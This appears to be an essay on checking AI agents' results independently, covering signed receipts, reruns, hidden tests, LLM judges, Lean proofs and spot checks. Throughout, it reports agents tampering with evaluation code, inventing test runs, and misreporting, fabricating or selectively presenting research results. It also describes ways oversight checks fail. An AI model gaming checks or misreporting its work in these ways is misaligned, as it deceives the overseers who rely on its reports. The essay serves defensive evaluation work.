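Maxwell's software signs receipts in a separate process and removes the key from the settings that tools can read. If the key is in a file on the same machine, the signing process also needs its own user account or container so that the agent's programs can't read the file. The records are complete only if every call passes through the signing process, because an agent with direct access to a command line can act without leaving a receipt.

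In some logs, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that this isn't enough without a secret, because anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate every hash.

Basu's method uses the same key to sign and to check, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. This is acceptable if the owner runs the harness herself, but if a vendor runs it, she has to trust the vendor. Maxwell uses public-key signatures, which let outsiders check a receipt without being able to forge one, but a dishonest vendor could still sign a false record.

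*Notarized Agents* (2026) distinguishes designs by who signs the receipt: the agent, a program run by the operator, or the service that received the request. For a refund, the strongest receipt would come from the payment service, since neither the agent nor its vendor could forge it. When tests run on the vendor's machine, no outside service can sign the result, so an owner who doesn't trust the vendor needs the tests to run on a server she controls.

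According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' output so that each company can confirm that its own model wrote earlier reasoning. Google's signatures also cover tool requests. Outsiders can't use either company's signatures as independent proof, and a signed request doesn't show what the tool returned.

### Genuine receipts for poor checks

A receipt shows only that a call was made and what it returned. The harness will sign a receipt for a command that just prints "212 passed", or for a wrong answer from a faulty tool. Basu found that 98.7% of the claims NabaOS rated "Fully Verified" were correct, and attributes most of the rest to errors in the tools' output. *Bounded Loops* states the same limit for its own records, which prove that a check returned a pass but not that the work should have passed.

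How much receipts help the owner therefore depends on her tests. Suppose, as before, that she starts with 70% confidence in an edit, that 98% of correct edits pass her tests, and that the agent skips the tests 30% of the time. Suppose also that receipts expose 94.2% of invented test runs, which is optimistic outside Basu's benchmark, and that she ignores any claim they expose.

| Wrong results that the tests miss | Her confidence after a claimed pass, without receipts | With receipts |
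|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 85% |
| 10% | 86% | 95% |
| 1% | 88% | 99% |

With her current tests, which miss 40% of wrong results, receipts add only five percentage points. Improving the tests until they miss 1% would add eight points without receipts. Doing both would add about nineteen points, because receipts ensure that the better tests ran.

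## Checking an agent's result independently

A signed receipt shows the owner that her tests ran on the delivered code, but it doesn't help those tests catch more errors. She can also ignore the agent's account and check the result by other means. These range from a rerun that takes a minute to a formal proof that may take longer than the original work.

### Running the check again

The easiest method is to repeat the agent's check in a clean environment (a fresh machine or container with only the delivered files and the software listed as required). The owner runs the agent's exact command on the delivered code, using her own copy of the tests, and gets a new list of passes and failures. This exposes code that works only on the agent's machine, for example because the agent installed a package there without listing it.

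Anyone checking an agent's result needs a separate copy of the tests, because the agent can tamper with its own. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of misleading test scores, including cases where agents changed the evaluation code to report success regardless of how they had performed.

A rerun repeats any weakness in the tests, and the software that counts the results can have faults too. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, audited the evaluators of several agent benchmarks and discarded all 37 tasks they had taken from Terminal-Bench. For 35 of them, the evaluator counted skipped tests as passes. Under that rule, the shop's 212 passes and 28 skipped invoicing tests would be reported as 240 passes. For another task, the evaluator gave opposite verdicts on the same solution in different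 runs, so a single rerun isn't always enough.

### Inspecting the end state

The owner can also inspect the end state directly, without relying on the agent's check, for example by querying the database for the 1,500-yen refund. The query takes almost no effort, but the owner has to write the success condition beforehand, which takes more thought. A mistake in that condition can produce a wrong verdict on every run.

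Even published benchmarks contain many such mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark that Advani used. In nine tasks the expected actions contradicted the airline's policy, in eight the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions, and in eight there were database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

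The selection method partly explains the doubling. The researchers began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, and dropping such tasks raises the average score. But they checked the flagged tasks by hand, and another team had already reported many of the same faults. If the newer benchmark kept some of these faults, a few of the successes Advani counted as false may have been real.

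### Conditions written by another agent

An owner who can't write the condition herself might ask an agent to do it. VerifierBench measures how well that works on 222 tasks: 95 about calling the right functions, 80 about the resulting state of an app or database, and 47 about changes to code. For each task, an agent gets the same instruction and environment a solver would get and writes a verifier, a program that returns "pass" or "fail" for any attempted solution.

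Yin and colleagues then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions. Of these, 1,566 were valid, including some that did the same task in different ways. The other 3,427 contained ordinary errors or deliberate attempts to fool the verifier. The table shows six of the 19 models, all run in the same harness.

| Model that wrote the verifiers | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
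|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% |

Every model was worse at accepting valid solutions (21.1% to 70.2%) than at rejecting invalid ones (79.2% to 96.3%). The benchmark's main score is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Astra had the highest score in the common harness, 62.1. Opus 4.8's score rose from 54.0 to 66.2 when it ran in Claude Code, and this was the highest score overall.

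A pass from an Astra verifier is strong evidence that an edit is correct. By the odds formula from earlier, it multiplies the odds by about 67.4/5.4, or 12.5, which would raise the shop owner's confidence in an edit from 70% to 97%. A fail would lower her confidence only from 70% to about 45%. A pass is therefore the more informative result here, whereas for an agent's own reports it was an admitted failure. The calculation assumes that her edits resemble the benchmark's cases, which the researchers constructed.

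In records from nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. Such a verifier looks perfect if its author tests it only on wrong solutions.

In one case, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier for a banking task that involved submitting a credit-card application and recording why the customer wanted to close an account. The verifier rejected any solution that used a tool outside its list of permitted tools. That list omitted a read-only query of the customer's past disputes, which the task allowed, so all nine valid solutions failed. The agent had tried the verifier on its own solution, but that solution didn't use the query, so it couldn't expose the mistake. The agent also ran out of test runs before its solution passed, and it admitted in its final response that it had not completed this test.

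Yin and colleagues traced the rejections in 16 such verifiers. In eight, the agent had never seen any valid solution pass, a problem that a positive control would catch. In the other eight, the agent had tested only solutions that its own unnecessary rule allowed. To catch this problem, the owner also needs a valid solution that does the task in a way the agent didn't have in mind.

### Tests the agent never sees

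Hidden tests, such as the known prices that the owner withholds from the agent, show how the delivered code handles cases the agent couldn't prepare for. They take time to write, and they stop being an independent check once the owner tells the agent which ones failed.

Keeping the answers hidden from an agent can be difficult. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found solutions in blogs, in the benchmark's published dataset, and in later versions of the code in the project's history. The owner has to remove any later version that contains the fix, and may have to block access to the web.

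Code can pass hidden tests and still be poor. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which project maintainers would have rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed. Tests seldom measure whether the next programmer can read the code.

### Reading the log as well as the outcome

Kirgis and colleagues argue that outcomes alone can't make an evaluation credible. Their remedy is log analysis, the systematic study of an agent's instructions, actions and outputs. They describe three ways in which a score can mislead:

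- **It can misstate what the agent is able to do.** Some agents that had to reproduce a paper's figures read the numbers from a text file instead of running the scripts. Errors also occur in the other direction. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research, an overly strict grader underrated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.
- **It can fail to predict how the agent will do in use.** GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores on the airline tasks. But when simulated customers pushed for something the policy forbade, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.
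- **It can hide harmful actions.** An agent that fails because of a typing error and one that deletes part of a project both get a zero.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that writing better benchmark tasks is not enough, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The outcome may be all that matters for a single piece of work, but an evaluation is meant to predict how the agent will do on the next one. A success that depended on a leaked answer is weak evidence that the agent will succeed again.

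Their procedure starts with one precise question, such as whether the agent changed the tests. The evaluator confirms that the log contains everything needed to answer it, writes a rubric, and compares the resulting labels with human judgments on logs not used to write the rubric. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) applies a similar method to 40 cybersecurity challenges to check whether the evaluation worked as intended. The shop's owner may likewise be able to use the harness's log to explain a pass that looks too good.

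### Doing the work twice

Rerunning a data analysis repeats its mistakes. Suppose a business owner asks for the average value of yen orders in September, and the agent's script gives 4,200 yen because it mistakenly includes orders that customers later returned. Running the script again will give the same figure.

In replication, a second person or agent answers the same question from the same raw data without seeing the first answer or script. If the second analyst leaves out returned orders and gets 3,900 yen, the difference reveals a choice that neither report may have mentioned. The owner then has to decide whether she wants the average to include returned orders.

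Replication takes about as much work as the original analysis, so the person checking the agent's result will probably reserve it for results that affect an expensive decision. It also won't reveal a mistake that both analyses share. If the database recorded some prices in the wrong unit, two careful analyses could agree on a wrong average.

### Second checks that share the first one's errors

Two checks are independent if the second is no more likely to miss an error when the first has missed it. A second model's check may not be independent, because the model may read the same misleading tool output or have learned the same false belief about the yen during training. The agent's wording can also mislead it. If the agent's report describes the task as "rounding prices correctly", a reviewer may check the rounding without checking whether the yen has subunits.

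The effect on a second check can be large. Suppose, as before, that 700 of 1,000 edits are right and 300 are wrong, and that the agent always runs the owner's tests. Suppose also that 180 of the wrong edits contain slips and 120 contain misunderstandings about currencies. As with the planted faults, the tests miss one slip in six and three misunderstandings in four, so they miss 30 slips and 90 misunderstandings, a total of 120 wrong edits, or 40% of the 300.

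The owner now adds a reviewer who also misses 40% of wrong edits overall. If the reviewer has the same weak spots as the tests, it misses one sixth of the remaining slips (5) and three quarters of the remaining misunderstandings (about 68). About 73 wrong edits then pass both checks, compared with 48 if the misses had been unrelated. If both checks miss a share m of the wrong edits, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

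share that passes both = m² + r × m(1 − m)

| Second check, with a 40% miss rate | Correlation of misses (r) | Wrong edits that pass both | Owner's confidence after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first verdict | 1 | 120 | 85% |
| Has the same weak spots | 0.34 | about 73 | 90% |
| Has unrelated misses | 0 | 48 | 93% |
| Misses 60% of slips but only 10% of misunderstandings | −0.29 | 27 | 96% |

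The last column assumes that the second check passes 98% of the correct edits that passed the first, or all of them if it only copies the first. The reviewer in the last row is poor at spotting slips but is the most useful of the four, because it catches what the tests miss. The owner should therefore choose a second check by testing it on faults that the first missed, rather than relying on its overall miss rate alone.

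Having a second model check a result may add little. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI submitted proofs for the ten research problems of First Proof, a mathematics challenge for AI systems. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the work included exchanges between an internal model and ChatGPT, partly for verification. Experts still found an error in a proof that OpenAI had been confident about. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs "is hard to establish without expert review".

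### Language models as judges

An LLM judge costs a small fraction of what a human reviewer does. It can also assess qualities that nobody can write a test for, such as whether a summary represents a paper fairly. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can competently judge work it couldn't reliably do, because looking for one kind of behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps.

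Judges have done well when they had evidence from outside the agent's account. Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full prompt, the log, the agent's submission and the benchmark's expected answer, but not the score. The judges' flags led the researchers to the faulty airline tasks, although people confirmed each one. The judge in the robot study by Bai and colleagues also did well with only the instructions and the last camera images. So did the judges of the archive answers, once they had the missing facts and were asked whether the answer was true.

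Such evidence doesn't guarantee a good verdict, since Advani's judges remained weak even with the official task specification. A company should test a judge on runs with known outcomes before using it to decide which runs need a stronger check.

### Judges that see a shortened record

Judges often get less than the full record of an agent's run. A harness may combine several operations into one step, a main agent may pass on only a subagent's conclusion, and software may cut the early part of a long session to save space. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested how this affects verdicts. They had seven models judge each of 2,203 recorded runs or pairs of runs from four benchmarks, both from the full record and with parts hidden.

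| What the researchers hid | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| The details of several operations, merged into one step | 31.0% |
| The work of a subagent, except for its result | 30.9% |
| The earlier history, replaced with a marker | 20.3% |

A verdict counts as lost if it was correct with the full record but then became wrong or was no longer given. The judge's instructions strongly affected which of these happened. When operations were merged, judges that simply gave a verdict lost 16.4% of their correct verdicts, with 15.8% becoming wrong. Judges that first had to identify their evidence and decide whether it was sufficient lost 34.5%, but only 10.6% became wrong. In the other cases, about 70% of their losses, they gave no verdict. The cautious judge is usually better for the owner, because a missing verdict prompts her to check for herself.

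Restoring the hidden records recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. Some of this recovery occurred because the models don't always give the same verdict on the same record. In a smaller experiment, asking two of the models again with the same shortened record recovered 22.5% to 33.1% of the lost verdicts. Giving them the complete records recovered 73.6% to 82.5%, so the missing evidence still explains much of the loss.

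The figures also overstate the net loss of accuracy, because they leave out wrong verdicts that became right when the record was shortened. Even with full records, the judges were far from reliable. Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, had a balanced accuracy of 56.9% to 76.5% across the four benchmarks when it gave direct verdicts. Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on each kind of case, so guessing between two options gives 50%.

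### Machine-checked proof

For mathematics, a proof assistant provides a much stronger check. It is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, a few axioms and theorems it has already checked. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician or a model wrote the code, and persuasive wording has no effect on it.

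If the kernel works correctly, an accepted proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms. The reader still has to check which axioms the author used. Lean lets an author fill a gap with `sorry` and compiles the file with only a warning. An author can also add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, which exposes both. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the author meant.

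On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announces Lean versions of "many of the proofs". These cover about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean versions could contain errors.

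Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after their release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated a central argument, and that two other manuscripts relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. A wrong sign is the kind of mistake that the proof assistant Lean catches, because the next step no longer follows. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said that OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts that had been verified in Lean.

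The size of the project makes a reliable check more important. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it offered a proof for every problem and 340 were right. A referee who approved all 340 and just 1% of the wrong proofs would approve about 37 wrong ones, so about one in ten approved proofs would be wrong. This is a good reason to publish the failed attempts too, as MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked OpenAI to do. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but is concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

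Formalising everything would take a lot of work. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's earlier resolution of a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that was not yet available in Lean.

Even a fully formalised proof doesn't show how the model found it, so claims about its history can still be false. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI published ten results by its Astra model in August 2026, and that the model had converted every proof into Lean. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. When OpenAI released more results in October, it said that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's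 *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results.

### The strongest method for each kind of output

The table gives the strongest method usually available for each of five kinds of work. The suggestions for literature reviews and web actions are based on the principles above, because none of these studies compares the methods directly.

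| Output | Strongest available method | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Hidden tests by someone other than the agent, run in a clean environment on the delivered version | Behaviour that no test covers, and code that is hard to maintain |
| Data analysis | Replication from the raw data by someone who hasn't seen the first answer | Errors in the data, and a question that both analysts misread |
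| Web actions | A query of the service's own records, against a condition fixed beforehand | Faults in the condition, and side effects that it doesn't mention |
| Literature review | A person compares each important claim with the cited passage, and a second search has to find papers already known to be relevant | Relevant papers that both searches miss, and disagreement about how much weight a study deserves |
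| Proofs | A complete Lean proof, with a list of the axioms it uses | Whether the formal statement is the intended one, and whether the result is new |

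## What people still have to judge

Hidden tests, database queries and Lean proofs all compare a result with something a person chose. If the shop's owner chose badly, her currency function can pass every check and still be useless to her. She has to decide what the function should do, whether the tests check that, how much error she can accept, and whether to use the code. If somebody offers her a proof that the function is correct, she also has to judge whether the proven statement matches what she meant.

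### What counts as a correct price

The owner asked for correct prices in every billing currency. At 150 yen to the dollar, a ten-dollar item costs 1,500 yen. But if 150 is the market rate and her bank charges 153 yen per dollar, she receives only $9.80 for those 1,500 yen. If she wants to receive the full ten dollars, the correct price is 1,530 yen. A test suite can check for either price, but she has to decide which one she wants.

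An agent can draft requirements for a person to correct. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 15 open research problems, which ten scientists proposed as follow-ups to their own papers. Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and grading criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits. One draft asked for faster results on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The edited version required the new method to match the older methods' final accuracy with at most half the measurements on at least four of the five. Another edit required the new method and its competitor to train on exactly the same data.

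### Whether the check tests the requirement

Agents in this benchmark had to run the experiments and write a paper. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a completeness check that took its list of expected experiments from the launch program, so the check reported 41 of 41 complete even though four planned experiments had never been scheduled. The agent did run this check and read its output correctly, but the list was incomplete, and somebody had to compare it with the original plan to see that. Lee and colleagues audited 64 runs by hand and found that the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work in 58 of them.

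The opinion piece from Microsoft recommends writing down what each check proves and what it takes to build. Most of the teams its author meets have never done this. For the shop, successful compilation proves only that the program can start. The tests prove that prices are right wherever they compare a price with a known value. Neither shows that the list of currencies is complete, but the owner can check it against last year's invoices.

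### How much error is acceptable

Rounding to the nearest yen changes the price of a 1,500-yen item by at most 0.03%, which few owners would mind. The chance that the whole function is wrong matters more, and in the earlier example it was still 15% after the agent ran the tests and they passed.

Whether 15% is acceptable depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose wrong yen prices would cost the shop $2,000 in refunds and lost orders. Checking one price per currency by hand costs $10 of the owner's time and would catch nine out of ten mistakes. The check would save an average of 0.15 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $270, so she should do it. If the function only labelled a chart for her staff and a mistake would cost $20, the check would save an average of $2.70 and she should skip it.

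Planted faults can help her estimate the probabilities, but she has to supply the costs. She also has to decide whose losses count, since the $2,000 leaves out customers who overpay and never notice.

### Whether a formal statement says what was meant

Suppose an agent offers a Lean proof that converting a price to yen and back adds or removes at most one cent. It writes the statement like this, where p is the price in cents:

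for every natural number p, toCents(toYen(p)) − p ≤ 1

Lean defines subtraction of natural numbers so that the result never falls below zero, which makes 3 − 5 equal to 0. The left-hand side is therefore 0 whenever the conversion loses money. A function that converts every price to zero yen satisfies the statement, and Lean would rightly accept a proof of it. The statement also needs the opposite condition, p − toCents(toYen(p)) ≤ 1, to express what the agent meant.

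Even the corrected statement doesn't establish that yen prices are right. The original bug turns 1,000 cents into 150,000 yen. If the reverse function also assumes that the yen has a hundred subunits, it turns the 150,000 yen back into 1,000 cents. The proof would then show that every possible price converts back to its original value, without revealing the bug. The owner needs a statement that includes a price from outside the program, for example that 1,000 cents must become 1,500 yen at a rate of 150.

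A theorem can also be true because nothing meets its assumptions. If an author assumes that every currency has a hundred subunits and that the yen has none, any conclusion follows from the contradiction.

A reviewer can catch many such mistakes by trying the statement on familiar cases. A correct function should satisfy it, a function that always returns zero should violate it, and at least one example should meet all the assumptions. This takes far less time than reading the proof, but the reviewer has to understand every definition in the statement, including the odd rule for subtraction. In research mathematics, few people may know both the subject and the formal language well enough.

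### What a manuscript doesn't show

Lee and colleagues had nine agents each write one paper on each of the 15 problems, for a total of 135. GPT-6 Astra read each paper with its code and logs and graded it four times. It found integrity defects in 114 papers. In 90, the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done. None of the papers met all the scientists' criteria. Only one met the criteria for both integrity and completeness, and it fell short of the standard the scientist had set for a successful result.

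EconoTimes covered the study in December in *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). The article describes the 58 lenient cases as self-assessments, but they were whole runs that the researchers had audited.

The figure of 114 depends on a strict rule that a paper fails if it misses a single integrity criterion. If papers had to meet only 90% of the criteria, 31 would pass instead of 21. The figure also depends on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12 for integrity where GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges had also written papers for the benchmark, but both rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the most honest.

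A reader who has only the manuscript cannot detect most of these defects. Typically, the paper reports a plausible but wrong number, such as 400 passes through the training data when the logs show 320, or ten repetitions when the agent ran nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers by hand. Of the 53 results that lacked proper support, 47 appeared in the agent's files but meant something different there. For instance, a single run's score was reported as an average. The researchers conclude that agents mostly misplace real numbers and seldom invent them. I think this conclusion is too strong. When the researchers slightly changed correct numbers, 88% of the altered values also appeared somewhere in the files, so an invented number could easily match an unrelated entry by chance. The recurring patterns, such as a standard deviation in place of a mean, are better evidence of misplacement.

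People who read only the paper can still judge its argument. Lee and colleagues gave the original scientists anonymous papers by three of the agents. The automated grader matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper had achieved its goal. It did worse on their 73 criticisms of quality and impact. The grading criteria covered 75% of these, and the grader matched the scientist's view on 64% of those covered. One scientist objected that a paper summarised earlier research without using it to explain why the new method was designed as it was, but the grader had rated the same discussion as substantive.

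### Undisclosed data and selected results

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found similar problems in two older research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a pattern-recognition task so that the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training. In one run, Agent Laboratory generated its own dataset to save time. In another, it tested its method on only part of the data it had been given and reported an accuracy slightly above the theoretical maximum. Neither run's paper disclosed the change.

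The researchers also examined how the agents choose which experiments to report. They took five finished experiments and reversed the order of their scores on the test data, so that the best experiment had the worst test score. Both systems favoured experiments with high test scores, even when the other results were poor. Selecting results this way makes a method look better than it is.

Shah told a conference on research integrity that the agents had fabricated results when experiments went badly, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*. The paper documents undisclosed artificial data and biased selection, which is a narrower finding.

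Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code for research by autonomous agents. In their test, a language model looking for faults in the research was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that generated 166 papers, already asks reviewers to compare each paper with its code, logs and raw data.

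### Sound engineering and a rejected paper

Access to the logs wouldn't have changed the verdict in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers and had the original authors review the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments.

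The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and writing code to reproduce their results. The researchers reviewed the logs and found no significant attempt to misrepresent the work. Subagents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check them, caught all five.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the first, they objected that the agent had picked the personality traits by hand, trained on little data without justifying the choice, and used a possibly circular measure. In the second, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had run the experiments and reported accurate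 numbers, but the results didn't support the conclusion.

AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections. The authors mainly added a judgment of how serious each one was. The AI reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, which was necessary. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

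Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. However, Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI reviewers' record is harder to interpret. The team's own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, and it might reject good papers too.

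### Who answers for the result

NDTV reports that the developers of the two older research agents took Shah's criticism seriously. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said such systems carry disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist, said his team doesn't advocate publishing the output as is. Both replies leave the user responsible for checking the output. This is reasonable only if the user can see what went wrong, so developers who leave the checking to users should also provide complete logs.

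The shop's owner has to refund the customers who overpaid. She might recover some of the money under a contract with the agent's vendor, but she is still responsible for the decision to accept the code, just as the person who authorises a laboratory report is responsible for that report.

In open-source software, it is often hard to tell who is responsible for a change. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Of the pull requests that people wrote with AI, 67.5% came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing, and most closed without an explicit review. Projects accepted such changes faster, and with less scrutiny, than changes from core members. If a change turns out to be wrong, there may be nobody who understood it when the project accepted it.

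### Reviewers' time, trust and expertise

Agents can produce work faster than people can check it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, the company had nearly reached that goal, and about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI authorship. Each reviewer's load doubled. Within months of the goal's announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

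The share of changes that developers later reversed or had to fix stayed flat, which is evidence that the quicker reviews did little harm. However, developers reverse or fix only the mistakes that somebody notices, and an error such as a slightly high price could remain in the code for years.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. For the heaviest users of agents, the rate fell below 30%. The same group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference comes from how these people already worked.

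Reviewers who do have time may still accept an agent's answer without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite older research in which people over-trusted automation that seemed competent, and other research in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

Some evidence suggests that people check agents' work too leniently. Gurram's annotators accepted plausible results from agents that had run no tool. One annotator in *Beyond fabrication* relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the first labels and changed five, each time to the stricter verdict that the number came from the wrong source. The annotator had therefore been too lenient the first time, even while looking for unsupported numbers with the evidence at hand. But neither study can show that people were lenient because a machine had done the work. An experiment could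 test this by giving two groups the same flawed report and telling only one that an agent wrote it.

Many reviewers also lack the knowledge to judge the work. Kirgis and colleagues point out that large AI conferences assign papers automatically, often to people who are inexperienced or work on something else. NeurIPS, one of the largest, doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line. When it had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The original authors could judge the agents' papers well because they had spent months on the same questions, but few results have a reader who knows the subject that well.

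### Checking fewer things and choosing them better

If reviewers can't check everything carefully, they should focus on places where a mistake is likely or would have serious consequences. Software can help find the likely mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that searches the agent's result files for each number in a paper, then compares the words around the number with the labels in the file. They also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the passage and the best-matching entries and asked whether the number was properly supported.

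They tested both on 129 numbers that people had labelled, 35 of which lacked proper support.

| Verdict of the software | Numbers | Without proper support |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 rejects the number | 27 | 24 |
| Only Opus 5.5 accepts it | 50 | 10 |
| Both accept it | 52 | 1 |

A person who read only the 27 numbers that Opus 5.5 rejected would find 24 of the 35 problems, compared with about seven if they read 27 numbers at random. The sample included more numbers that the program accepted than a typical paper would, so the proportions will differ elsewhere. A supported number can also come from a badly designed experiment, as the papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues show.

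The reviewer has to judge which mistakes would do the most harm. The price customers pay deserves more attention than the wording of a comment in the shop's code, and a paper's main result deserves more than a figure in its appendix.

A reviewer who checks only the most prominent claims can miss worse problems in the others. GPT-6 Astra rated Claude Opus 5.5 highly for integrity after examining a few headline numbers in each of its papers. The tracing program could confirm only 14% of all the numbers in those papers, compared with 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reports its headline numbers more carefully than the rest, but they haven't confirmed this. Checking some claims at random would guard against missing such problems.

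### The arithmetic of spot checks

Suppose that a share r of an agent's verification claims are false, and the owner inspects n of them at random. Each inspection compares the claim with the complete log and always recognises a false one. The chance that she finds at least one is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 5% of claims are false, 59 inspections give her a 95% chance of finding at least one. Rarer problems take many more.

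| Share of claims that are false | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Inspecting a sample of claims can uncover some false ones and still miss most of them. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, inspecting 59 at random would reveal about three of the false claims and miss about 47.

If the owner inspects 60 claims and finds no false ones, the 95% upper limit on the share of false claims is still 4.9%. If the inspector overlooks 40% of false claims, the limit rises to about 8%, and the number of inspections required rises from the 59 in the table to 99. The count should also start again when the vendor replaces the model, because the new one may have a different rate of false claims.

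Random sampling works well for estimating how often an agent makes false claims, but it offers little protection against a single disastrous one. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 claims concern code that charges customers. A random sample of 60 claims would include about one of them on average. If exactly one of the 20 is false, the sample has a 94% chance of missing it.

The owner could instead inspect all 20 payment claims and 40 of the other 980. If those 40 are all true, the upper limit for the other claims is 7.2%, compared with 4.9% from 60 random inspections, but she will have inspected every claim that could cost her customers money. She should also test the payment code itself, for example by buying an item in yen and comparing the amount on her card statement with the price she meant to charge.
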